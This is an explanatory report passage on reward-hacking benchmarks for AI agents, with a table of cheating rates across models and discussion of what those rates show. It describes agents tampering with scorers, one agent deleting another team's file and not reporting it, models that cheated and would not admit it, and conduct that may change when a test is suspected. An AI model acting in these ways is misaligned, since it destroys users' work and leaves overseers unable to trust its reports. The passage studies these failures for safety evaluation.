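The safety company Gray Swan published comparable figures for 20 models in December 2026. The reward hacking test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent must free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent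 deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the leading models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't have trained on them directly. It pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

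The low rates are good evidence that training on a flawed reward function doesn't always produce an agent that cheats everywhere. Every large developer trains on imperfect checkers, and some of their models still do ordinary work honestly nearly all the time.

However, an average can hide a consistent weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Rates also depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chances to skip checks or tamper with the code that evaluates them, found rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 older models. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not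 admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model that tries to satisfy its grader could also do well on a test like Gray Swan's if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The experiment with the added line about a benchmark suggested that some of Claude Fable 5.2's good conduct may depend on suspecting a test. Gray Swan's figures don't distinguish such conduct from honesty that would last without an observer.

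They are even weaker evidence about the reward functions used to train the models. One developer might repair its checkers until cheating no longer earns reward, while another might leave the faulty checkers in place and add training that discourages cheating in general. Both could release a model that cheats in 1% of runs, but the second developer's checkers would still reward cheating the next time it trained a model on them. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and it is also expanding its alignment training.
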